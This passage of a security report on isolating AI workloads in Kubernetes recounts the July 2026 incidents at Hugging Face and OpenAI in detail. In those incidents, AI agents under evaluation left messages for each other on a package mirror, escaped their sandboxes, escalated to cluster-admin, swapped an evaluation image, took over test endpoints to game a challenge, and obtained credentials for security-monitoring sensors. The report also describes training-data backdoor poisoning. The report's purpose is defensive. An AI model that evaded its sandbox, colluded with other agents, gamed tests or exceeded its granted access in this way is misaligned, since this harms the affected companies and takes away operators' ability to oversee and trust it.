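The other indirect route is through a service that every workload has to use. A cluster without internet access still needs software packages, so administrators often set up a mirror, an internal server that fetches packages from public repositories and stores copies. Even a strict network policy has to let most pods contact it.

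A mirror that fetches packages on request is connected to the internet, and a flaw in it may let an isolated pod use that connection. The mirror also links tenants to each other, because someone who can replace a stored package can run code in every pod that later installs it, with the rights of that pod's service account. In the example cluster, an attacker could use this to move from training to evaluation without making any request that RBAC would refuse.

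A separate, read-only mirror for untrusted workloads would remove most of this risk, especially if pods check packages against a list of known fingerprints. Vercel, a cloud company that runs sandboxes for AI agents, warns that an agent doesn't need to break out of its virtual machine if the designers have overlooked even one network path. Weaknesses beneath the permission system contributed to the July 2026 intrusions.

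### Lightweight virtual machines

A microVM is a lightweight virtual machine that gives each pod its own kernel. It starts faster and uses less memory than a conventional virtual machine. Two common choices are Firecracker, which AWS developed, and Kata Containers, which runs Kubernetes pods in virtual machines. E2B says that Copy Fail could not reach its host machines because every sandbox ran in a Firecracker microVM. An attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape from the microVM.

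Researchers found several such flaws in 2026. Most were in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, or in the host kernel around it. The Hacker News (2026) lists three that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published: ITScape in June, Januscape in July and Zapscape in August. According to SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, Januscape had been in Linux for 16 years, but most standard installations run the affected code only if they allow one virtual machine to run inside another.

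PwnEscape, which became public in October, affected ordinary installations. The host kernel used information that a virtual machine attached to its network packets without properly checking it. A malicious virtual machine could exploit this to read the host's memory and, in laboratory tests, to change it. Gerke, in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*, reports that a researcher read host memory on Vercel's production sandboxes, about 32 bytes per packet. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* gives the vulnerability a severity score of 9.3 and reports no confirmed attacks using it.

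The software around the virtual machine can fail too. Firecracker has a companion program that confines an attacker who has escaped the virtual machine, but AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a flaw in it that could let someone overwrite files on the host. Before version 3.31.0, Kata Containers' default settings gave anyone who could create a pod too much control over which of the node's files the virtual machine could access. GCVE (2026) reports that an attacker could use this to expose the node's whole disk.

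Despite these cases, microVMs seem well worth the effort for evaluations in which a model writes and runs its own programs. Ed Woodruff, a security engineer quoted by Cybernews, argues that the kernel contains orders of magnitude more vulnerabilities than the software that separates virtual machines. Containers are exposed to far more of the kernel's code than virtual machines are.

The slowdown from a microVM is harder to judge for GPU work, because none of these security tests measured it for training or inference jobs. The host can assign a whole GPU to the virtual machine, so calculations run directly on the device and should lose little speed. Starting the pod and moving data between the processor and the GPU may take longer. The larger loss is often idle capacity, because only one pod can use the GPU. An organisation should time its own jobs before it decides. Assigning the whole GPU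 also has a security advantage, because the GPU driver and its helper programs run inside the virtual machine, and an attacker who exploits a flaw like NVIDIA's gets root only there.

### Dedicated nodes

An administrator can instead reserve a group of nodes for each tenant. If the coding agent's pods run only on the agent's nodes, an escape from a container no longer exposes the pipeline's token. According to the Kubernetes documentation, this causes fewer compatibility and performance problems than sandboxing and makes it easier to charge each tenant for what they use. The GPUs run at full speed, but one team's idle nodes can't run another team's queued jobs.

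How well dedicated nodes isolate tenants depends on what else runs on them. An attacker who takes over a dedicated node gets the credentials of the kubelet and of any monitoring or storage pod there, and may be able to use them to reach other tenants' nodes. The administrator therefore also has to limit what those credentials permit, or give the tenant a separate cluster.

### Fewer kernel capabilities

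Removing capabilities requires no extra hardware and doesn't slow the workload, but few developers do it. Liu and colleagues examined 150 open-source Kubernetes projects, and 112 of them, about 75%, did not set capabilities. Their containers keep whatever the container software grants by default, often 14 capabilities. Only 29 projects, about 19%, removed all capabilities before adding back any they needed.

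KubeCap, the researchers' tool, tries to work out which capabilities a program needs. It finds the program that a container starts and traces which system calls the code could make. It then looks up the capabilities those calls require, using rules that a language model helped extract from the kernel's source code, and writes new settings that grant only those capabilities. On ten projects, it removed 55% of the capabilities on average, and the analysis took at most a few minutes.

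Two of the ten are similar to the privileged software on a GPU cluster. One is Intel's device plugin, which ran in privileged mode with all 41 capabilities. KubeCap classified 35 of them as unnecessary, but the researchers did not deploy the plugin to check that it still worked without them. The other is Amazon's network plugin. It still worked after KubeCap removed one of its two listed capabilities, but it crashed when the researchers turned off privileged mode. Because that mode normally grants every capability, the 50% reduction that the paper reports for this plugin probably provides little protection.

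The language model's rules also need checking, since the researchers inspected 97 of the more complicated ones and found only 77 correct. A wrong rule could break a program or leave it with a capability it doesn't need. KubeCap currently analyses only programs written in Go, while most training code is in Python. The researchers also didn't test it on GPU workloads.

How much removing capabilities helps depends on the flaw. GhostLock required none, so removing them would not have stopped it. But Cybernews also describes a kernel flaw, CVE-2026-72018, that an attacker can exploit only with the capability to administer the network. A training job can safely run without that capability, but Amazon's network plugin needs it and failed its health checks when it was removed.

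## The July 2026 intrusions at Hugging Face and OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained administrative rights on Kubernetes clusters at two companies. They did so first at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public, and eight days later on one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Both companies have published accounts detailed enough to identify the permissions that allowed most of the steps, which is rare for a real intrusion.

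### The evaluation

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards reduced so that the test would show the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox that could reach a package mirror but not the internet. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Agents began leaving each other messages on the mirror, mostly about these unsolved tasks. They then reached the internet through the mirror and guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI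 says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

### From one dataset worker to cluster-admin

Hugging Face runs worker programs that read and convert the datasets people upload. On 11 July, agents uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in this software. One flaw made a worker return the contents of files in its own pod, and another let the agents run code there. The first flaw was serious on its own because the pod's settings included cloud keys and a database password with no expiry date.

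Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is the company's own timeline of what followed. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) quotes it at length and identifies the permission behind each step. Delinea sells credential-management tools and recommends them in the article, but Hugging Face itself disclosed the mistakes that Delinea lists. The table combines Delinea's account with times from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

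| Time on 11 July (UTC) | What the agent gained | What allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | The worker pod's own token | Kubernetes puts a token in every pod by default |
| Before 19:53 | The node's cloud credentials | Pods could contact the cloud metadata service |
| Before 19:53 | Tokens for the storage driver's service account | The node's identity could request them |
| 19:53 | Root on a node | The driver's role could create pods anywhere, and no admission rule refused privileged pods |
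| 20:23 to 21:32 | 136 credentials | One secret held them all |
| 21:23 | Access to the company's private network | The secret included a key for adding devices to that network |
| 22:43 | cluster-admin on two clusters within a second | Clusters shared one connector credential, bound to system:masters |

These steps took 12 hours and 33 minutes, which fits OpenAI's statement that the agents went from one pod to administrative access in under 13 hours.

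The worker's own token gave the agent little access. But any pod could get its node's cloud credentials from the metadata service, and on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, a node also uses those credentials to log in to the cluster. The API server therefore accepted the agent as the node.

A node can request tokens for the pods it runs, because its kubelet has to supply them. The agent used this right to obtain 24-hour tokens for the storage driver. The cluster could not have worked without this right, so granting it was not an administrator's mistake.

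Hugging Face acknowledges that it was a mistake to give the storage driver a role that could create pods in any namespace. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* describes how the agent asked the API server what the driver was allowed to do, then immediately used those permissions to create a privileged pod with the node's disk mounted. The agent became root and set up pods on eleven nodes. These pods could restart themselves, so deleting them would not have been enough to remove the agent.

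No admission rule blocked the privileged pod. Hugging Face lists this as a separate mistake and has since tightened its admission controls. But such a rule might not have been enough without a narrower role for the driver, which could also have created pods in the namespaces that administrators exempt for privileged software.

Permission to create pods in any namespace also gave the agent access to nearly every secret in the cluster. The agent read many of them, including a production secret with 136 keys. Hugging Face wrote of this step that "everything that follows, on this day and the next, descends from it". RBAC can limit an identity to particular secrets by name, but not to particular keys inside a secret. A workload that used one of the 136 keys therefore needed permission to read all of them. Splitting the secret would have been somewhat less convenient, but it would have made it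 possible to give each workload only the keys it needed.

One of the two most important keys could add devices to Hugging Face's private network. Its holder counted as part of the automated build system, so the new devices could reach that system's internal machines and, through them, other services. The agents used the key for 181 enrolments during the campaign.

The other credential belonged to a connector, a service through which people and software reached Hugging Face's clusters. Hugging Face had given the connector the same credential on many clusters and bound its identity to system:masters, a group that skips authorisation checks. When the agent used the credential, the connector returned a list of every cluster it served. Within a second the agent had cluster-admin on two of them, and it went on to reach most of the clusters with that binding. Because the clusters shared the credential,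 administrators could not have narrowed its permissions for one cluster alone, and they could not tell from the logs which cluster it had been stolen from.

Giving each cluster its own limited connector credential is a better candidate for the most valuable single fix than blocking the metadata service. Delinea ranks the block first because it is a simple configuration change near the start of the path. But the block closes one route to a node's credentials, while separate connector credentials would have confined any intruder to one cluster, however they got in. They would not have protected the other 135 keys, some of which opened services outside Kubernetes.

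### The permissions that held

Another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, followed only the first part of the same path. According to OpenAI, it ran code on a different dataset worker and obtained that node's temporary credentials, which let it read the node and its pod. When it tried to list more of the cluster or read Kubernetes secrets, the API server denied its requests.

Node credentials were therefore not enough to take over the cluster. Hugging Face's cluster limited what a node could see, and this limit worked against a capable attacker with valid credentials. The successful agent got around it by using the node's right to request tokens to act as the storage driver, which had no comparable limit. OpenAI doesn't report whether the GPT-5.6 agent also tried this.

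Other refusals also mattered. Delinea lists these from Hugging Face's timeline:

- The node's cloud role refused every request that would have changed cloud resources.
- The cloud provider refused 84 operations on stored credentials and cluster encryption keys.
- The agents could not connect to the main production database, which accepted connections only from approved addresses over a private link.
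- Rules on what the build system could execute stopped an attempt to compromise it.
- A list of permitted web addresses stopped the agents' first attempts to make a worker contact the metadata service for them.

None of these required anyone to notice the attack, which is an advantage when agents try thousands of actions over a weekend. Of roughly 17,600 recorded actions, only 271 belonged to the phases in which the agents moved through Hugging Face's internal systems. Most actions failed. But a single refusal gave less protection against many agents than it would have against one, because the agents shared what they learned. For example, agents posted a stolen Hugging Face credential on their message board, and a different agent later used it to read protected data.

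The agents' aims also partly explain the limited damage. They had marked their destructive cloud requests as dry runs, which test whether a request would be allowed without carrying it out. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Most of the items on this list protected systems outside the clusters, so an intruder with the same cluster-admin rights who wanted to delete or alter models would have met fewer obstacles than the list suggests.

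### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI's summary describes administrator-equivalent access to one connected Hugging Face cluster and a privileged pod in another. Hugging Face describes cluster-admin rights gained on two clusters within a second, and access to most of the others. OpenAI's report is not entirely consistent, since it also mentions administrative and host-level access "across multiple Hugging Face clusters".

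The two companies' descriptions probably differ partly because Hugging Face describes the rights the agent held, while OpenAI describes how the agent used them. OpenAI at one point calls the access "read-only inventory access", which may accurately describe what the agent did with it. But members of system:masters are not limited to reading, and early on 12 July agents also created pods in connected clusters, which requires more than read-only rights. Hugging Face's description is more useful for judging the danger of a shared credential.

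The companies also disagree about times. Hugging Face says the agent read the worker's token at 10:10, but OpenAI dates the first confirmed command on a worker to 16:07. OpenAI also lists the discovery of a private key in a production secret at 19:32, about 20 minutes before Hugging Face says the agent became root on a node. Many agents were working at once and the companies had different logs, so each may have recorded events that the other missed.

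The discrepancy affects the lessons of the case as well as its chronology. In Hugging Face's version, the agents reached the important secrets after becoming root and taking over the storage driver's identity. OpenAI writes that an agent used a compromised worker's service-account token to read the connector's secret. If this means the worker's own account, that account could already read secrets it didn't need, and blocking privileged pods would not have protected them. It may instead mean a token that the agent obtained through the worker. Since either reading is possible, cluster operators have reason to check what ordinary workloads can read.

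A third disagreement is over how the agents used the key that signed Hugging Face's identity tokens. An agent that held this key could create valid tokens for itself. Hugging Face observed agents using such tokens only to read their own private datasets. OpenAI reports that an agent used a forged token to download a private 731 MB file from another user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, a related cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI published a month later and could examine its agents' records, so its account is probably more complete on this point.

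*Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, provides some evidence from outside both companies. It describes two public repositories where the agents stored tools, stolen files and command output. A monitoring system catalogued 544 objects there and retrieved 510 of them. Their upload times run from 17:01 on 11 July to 01:38 the next morning, which supports the companies' shared view that most of the escalation happened that evening.

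### What the agents reached, and how Hugging Face responded

OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network, several cloud environments and its staff messaging service. According to Hugging Face's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges. The agents also read some operational records of search queries.

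Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company verified that its published packages and container images were clean. But the agents were able to change code. On 13 July, they modified a private repository, proposed a change and triggered an automated build. The proposal was closed without being merged. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* similarly distinguishes between having write access and shipping a malicious package.

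Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses language models to sort through security signals, correctly connected the signs of an attack but did not give the alert a high enough priority to call the staff on duty. The agents spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems, including a weekend, and their last recorded action was on the afternoon of Monday 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days later, before it knew whose agents were responsible.

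Most of the company's fixes address a step in the intrusion. It closed the flaws in dataset processing, blocked all pods from the metadata service and tightened admission control. It shut down the connector and began to rebuild it. It gave more workloads their own cloud identities so they would no longer need stored keys. To catch stolen credentials sooner, it promised tighter rules on where requests may come from and tools that flag a token used from an unexpected place. High-priority alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day.

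After the intrusion, Hugging Face replaced all the tokens and credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had never entered, and rebuilt a core cluster from scratch as a precaution. The agents had compressed and disguised the data they took, and the first automated search of the captured traffic missed roughly three quarters of the stolen secrets. Because systems shared long-lived credentials, the company couldn't easily prove which ones were still safe.

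### OpenAI's shared package credential

Before agents attacked Hugging Face, they had misused a shared credential at OpenAI. OpenAI's research workloads installed software through Artifactory, a package mirror made by JFrog, and many of them logged in with the same credential. OpenAI calls this a reader credential, but agents were able to use it to write files that other workloads could then read.

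On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that was missing a protein database left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Agents in other containers found such notes and began to reply, which defeated part of the isolation between workloads. This required no software flaw, because even containers perfectly sealed off from their neighbours could exchange messages through a service that all of them were allowed to use.

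On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator's credential for Artifactory. They created two accounts with administrative rights and installed plugins that ran their commands. In early July, OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and rebuilt the service. It also removed the shared credential from new research workloads and blocked requests that could exploit the flaw.

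Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service on 8 July, one day after the cybersecurity evaluations resumed. This route required no login, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference. The agents also started a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names. On 9 July, Artifactory issued agents with anonymous tokens that were valid for a year but did not give administrative rights.

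Removing the shared credential was sensible, but it took away only one of the agents' ways to get access. An administrator who replaces a shared credential with one for each workload also has to check what the service accepts from callers with no credential. Read-only access would have mattered just as much, because workloads that can't write to a mirror can't use its files or folders to leave messages for each other.

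### The substituted evaluation image

On 9 July, an agent used Artifactory to tamper with an evaluation component. Many tests start from a container image, which contains the program to be attacked and the files around it. Artifactory kept copies of these images as well as of software packages. The agent exploited a flaw in how Artifactory stored these copies, causing it to save the agents' own image under the name of a trusted CyberGym image.

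The agent aimed to have its own target machine start from the false image. This would have given it control of the target from the start, and it could have completed its task without finding the intended vulnerability. Other workloads that requested the trusted image by name could also have received the false one.

OpenAI confirmed that the substitution succeeded but found no evidence that any workload downloaded or ran the image, so no test result is known to have been affected. The case still shows that someone can change what a test measures without any permission in the namespace where it runs. In the example cluster, the evaluator's role, bindings and task files would look normal. If the evaluation job identified the image by a fingerprint of its contents instead of by name, a substitute would not run.

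The agents used a leaked credential to store the false image in someone's account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI's permission system had no control over that account, so strict limits on which outside services the mirror could contact would have been a more practical protection than permissions.

### 19 July: cluster-admin at OpenAI

On 13 July, agents took control of Artifactory again through a new flaw and stole the key it used to sign administrators' tokens. They left key material and code for forging tokens in parts of its storage that anyone could read without logging in. Six days later, agents in another evaluation, running on a different unreleased model, found these files and used them to make themselves administrators of Artifactory.

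The events below come from OpenAI's report.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual use of identities |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets from a cloud service for storing credentials |
| 15:59 | Agents escape from a container and become root on a node |
| 16:35 | Agents create a privileged pod, and soon afterwards another one mounts a copy of a node's disk |
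| 16:50 to 17:00 | An agent takes over the connections to its test's target container |
| 17:34 | Agents solve the intended challenge |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation |

The agents escaped by exploiting a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel, using an exploit they adapted to the node's version. Their next steps resembled those at Hugging Face. According to the presentation that Willison quotes, agents obtained cloud credentials from the metadata service, found service accounts with too many permissions, and eventually became cluster-admin. They also created privileged pods with access to a node's disk. Two companies with experienced engineers had left several of the same gaps open, which suggests that such gaps are common.

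OpenAI has published less detail than Hugging Face about the roles involved. According to its report, agents used an identity connected with Kubernetes secrets to create tokens for controllers, then used those tokens to start the first privileged pod. The report doesn't give the accounts' names or permissions, so outsiders can't tell which binding an administrator should have removed.

Agents stole tokens that belonged to an automated build pipeline, and used cloud credentials to list and read the 956 secrets. They read the secrets more than an hour before they escaped to the node and became root there, so they did not need the escape to get them. As at Hugging Face, one identity had access to a very large collection of credentials. These included Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A build pipeline has no obvious need for the sensor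 credentials, and an intruder who holds them may be able to interfere with intrusion detection.

Agents also used the credentials they obtained to create load balancers, which direct outside traffic to services in a cluster. This may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. It shows how administrative rights can undo a network boundary that an ordinary workload couldn't cross.

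Inside the evaluation, an agent replaced the programs that listened for connections to its target container. OpenAI notes that other agents were connecting to these endpoints. Half an hour later, agents solved the assigned challenge by exploiting the memory flaw it was meant to test. An automated score for that challenge might have looked legitimate, even though agents had just taken over part of the test.

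OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products. It rebuilt the cluster and its database and storage, and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. It also took Artifactory out of the research environment and now requires untrusted model code to run in virtual machines.

The evidence for the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure is thinner than for the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their review did not cover the compromise or OpenAI's own investigation. (METR took no payment for the work but used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.) The account of 19 July therefore rests mainly on OpenAI, which engaged the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. OpenAI published embarrassing details, such as the number of secrets involved, so it is less likely to have deliberately played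 down the incident. It is less certain that OpenAI found everything, because agents had obtained credentials for its monitoring tool.

### Alerts that did not stop the evaluation

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent use the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and understood that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The activity continued until it overloaded Artifactory on 4 July, and responders discovered only then that agents had become its administrators.

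OpenAI's incident-response leaders did not yet recognise the importance of the message board, and the evaluations resumed two days after that discovery. Better logging would probably not have changed the decision of 27 June, because the responders already knew the essential facts. Nobody seems to have treated a program under test as an intruder whose access had to be removed. The responders would presumably have acted differently if an unknown person had been scanning the network through the same service.

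Even on 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the first alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. In that time, the agents read the 956 secrets, escaped to the node and created privileged pods. An organisation that relies on people to contain an agent would have to act within minutes, which is difficult without a prepared way to stop a whole class of jobs at once, such as the one OpenAI is now building.

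OpenAI has also expanded the software that monitors its models' written reasoning. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this comparison knowing what to look for, and the people who received the alert of 27 June had decided to let the test continue.

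The two companies took several days to realise that they were investigating the same agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion at Hugging Face had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored outside OpenAI, and contacted Hugging Face again so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own intrusion.

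## What one role can do to data, models, deployments and evaluations

The agents that gained administrative rights in July 2026 mostly used them to read, but the same rights would have let them change datasets, models and test results. Reading and changing cause different kinds of harm, and an organisation that monitors for one can easily miss the other.

In the example cluster, an administrator can get to the datasets and checkpoints even though their storage has its own permissions. Anyone with cluster-admin can read the secrets that contain the storage credentials, or start a pod under a service account that already has access. The table shows what this role can do to each kind of asset.

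| Asset | Harm of reading | Harm of changing | What might reveal a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Private data leaks, along with any passwords stored beside it | Models learn something their developers didn't intend, or work stops because data is missing | Comparison with an independent copy |
| Checkpoints | Someone else can run the model or build on it | The developer tests or releases a damaged or different model | A fingerprint of the file from the end of training |
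| Training runs | Competitors learn methods and settings | Computing time is wasted and researchers draw wrong conclusions | Repeating part of the run with clean software |
| Deployments | Customers' conversations leak | Every user gets altered answers at once | Complaints, or comparison with the approved version |
| Evaluations | Answers leak into training data | The developer believes something false about the model | Records that the role can't edit |

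Reading a file leaves the original intact, so the only evidence may be an access log or an unusually large transfer. Taking data this way can still be a serious crime. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a jury convicted an engineer of economic espionage and theft for stealing thousands of pages of Google's AI trade secrets. The OECD's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets; Economic Espionage Charges Overturned* (2026) reports that a judge later overturned the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that the engineer intended to benefit China, but the conviction for theft stands.

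### Datasets: leaks and deletion

A single storage link at Microsoft allowed both kinds of harm. The company's AI researchers published a SAS token on GitHub to share training data for image recognition. A SAS token is a signed link that gives access to data in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It can cover a single file, but TechTarget reports that this one covered the entire storage account.

The account contained 38 terabytes of private files. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* lists backups of two employees' workstations, passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. According to The Stack, the files had been exposed for three years. An attacker could also have used the link to put malicious code into the AI models stored in the account, and that code could have run on the machines of people who later downloaded a model.

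Wiz discovered the problem in June 2023 and alerted Microsoft. Fortune (2023) quotes Microsoft's conclusion that the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Wiz's scan of a small portion of the files, which found credentials for Azure, Slack and other services. Microsoft could be right if all of those credentials had expired or gave access to nothing important.

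The link failed in the same way as the Kubernetes "edit" role that the administrator accidentally bound across the example cluster. The researchers had a good reason to grant access, but one setting made the grant far too broad.

Deletion is the simplest way to change a dataset. 星島頭條's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, describes Beijing's first criminal case over the destruction of AI models. In summer 2024, a technology company moved its AI drama department to a new cluster and told the staff they would lose access to the old one. In September, an engineer from the department logged in to the old cluster with a password that still worked. The engineer used the highest administrator rights to start deleting a directory that belonged to the company's AI games department, then went home.

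Maintenance staff noticed the deletion 17 hours later, after the company had lost 89 terabytes of training material and models. If the deletion ran at a steady rate, it destroyed about five terabytes an hour, so stopping it within ten minutes would have saved about 99% of the data.

The engineer claimed to have thought the files were useless. Prosecutors concluded that the engineer had promised the company's computing power to an acquaintance and wanted to make room for that person's models. The court sentenced the engineer to five years and ten months in prison, and an appeal failed. The motive affected the punishment, but an honest mistake made with the same leftover rights would have destroyed just as much.

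### Datasets: 250 poisoned documents

Additions to a dataset are harder to notice than deletions, and they can be very small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to plant backdoors in language models, meaning unwanted behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text. Souly and colleagues asked whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

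The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter at every size, and also tried half and twice that amount for the two smaller sizes. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and trained three models for every combination, 72 in total. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successful attack would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but normal text when the trigger was absent.

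The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so the poisoned share of the largest model's training data was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

Nobody would notice such a change from the size of the dataset.

The experiment has important limits. Thirteen billion parameters is small by current standards, and a model that produces gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger. In smaller experiments, the researchers tested backdoors that would be more useful to an attacker. One made a partly trained model switch from English to German. Another, added during fine-tuning (a shorter, later stage of training), made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. In both cases, the number of poisoned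 examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. However, further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, so a developer might partly remove a backdoor without knowing it was there.

Souly and colleagues were mainly concerned with outsiders, who would have to publish documents on the web and hope that a developer collected them. Someone with write access to the finished dataset can poison it more easily, because they can add documents after the developer's filters have run. Ordinary tests can miss the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. The developer is more likely to detect the change if it records fingerprints of the files after filtering and compares them again just before training. This works only if the role that can change the files can't also change the fingerprints.

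### Training runs: the ByteDance case

A saboteur can also interfere with training itself. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for this in August 2024, but the intern and former colleagues still disagree about how much interference took place.

ByteDance said the intern had been "maliciously interfering" with a model's training and that the company's commercial services were unaffected, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. In an internal notice that November, ByteDance dated the attacks to June and July and attributed them to the intern's anger over how the team allocated resources. The company sued the former intern for 8 million yuan in compensation and a public apology, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*.

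The most dramatic claims about the damage came from WeChat group messages on 18 October 2024. According to one, quoted in ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*, the code had spread to more than 8,000 chips and losses might exceed tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called this seriously exaggerated, and later accounts also suggest a smaller scale. Colleagues have described two affected projects. One used fewer than 100 GPUs, and the other started with about as many as the intern's own project, which had a thousand or more.

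In an October 2026 podcast interview, the intern admitted to stopping or stalling the jobs of another intern, who had allegedly been taking other people's computing time. The interviewee said this happened about five times over ten days, called it simple justice, and denied touching anyone else's experiments.

Less than 13 hours later, former colleagues published a very different account, and five of them vouched for it by name. *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes their account in detail. The colleagues say the sabotage began in March 2024 and lasted almost five months. Its first target was LlamaGen, a small image-generation project whose model would not train properly. They say the intern had mixed random noise into the weights of a component the project used. The trouble ended when LlamaGen's author downloaded a clean copy from elsewhere,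 but at the time nobody suspected that a person had caused it.

The colleagues say the intern then turned to Goku, a video-generation project, and altered the cluster's copy of PyTorch, the library that ran the training. Runs crashed or went off course while some logged values still looked normal.

Large training runs often fail without sabotage, which makes sabotage easier to hide. Meta's Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a run on 1,000 GPUs would stop about once every two days. According to the colleagues, Goku first crashed every day or two, which would have seemed normal. They say it later crashed every two or three hours, which was far too often. Even then, the team looked for faults in the infrastructure. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching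 the runs around the clock, and the colleagues say the intern attended the meetings about the failures.

On 30 July, someone noticed altered PyTorch code on one machine. According to login records, only the machine's owner and the intern had used it. The next day, a colleague found suspicious files in the intern's directory.

虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) explains why the intern had so much access. Researchers on large projects routinely need to log in to training machines and modify the software there. The group's shared storage let members edit each other's files so that they didn't have to keep several copies of enormous datasets. ByteDance's security team monitored for outside intruders and data leaks, but not for one colleague sabotaging another's experiment.

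A court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all internship wages. 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) attributes this to a judgment that Bloomberg read. The court rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

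The judgment doesn't settle what happened, because stopping a colleague's jobs five times could also be a breach of contract. The colleagues' account explains more of the evidence, including the altered library, and they have risked their reputations on it. But they chose which files to publish, and neither ByteDance nor the intern had responded to their new claims when 凤凰网 reported them. Even by the intern's account, one team member could stop another's training at will, and the only protection against this was colleagues' restraint.

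### Deployments: the Grok system prompt

Changes to a deployed model reach customers immediately and require no training. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to mention claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it did this even when users asked about unrelated topics.

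Someone edited Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives with each user's message. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI said that the unauthorised change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had "circumvented" the company's review process for prompts. xAI didn't explain in the statement how the person did this. Anyone with access to the prompt may have been able to skip the review, or the person may have had the right to override it. Either way, one person could change what Grok told the public without anyone else's agreement.

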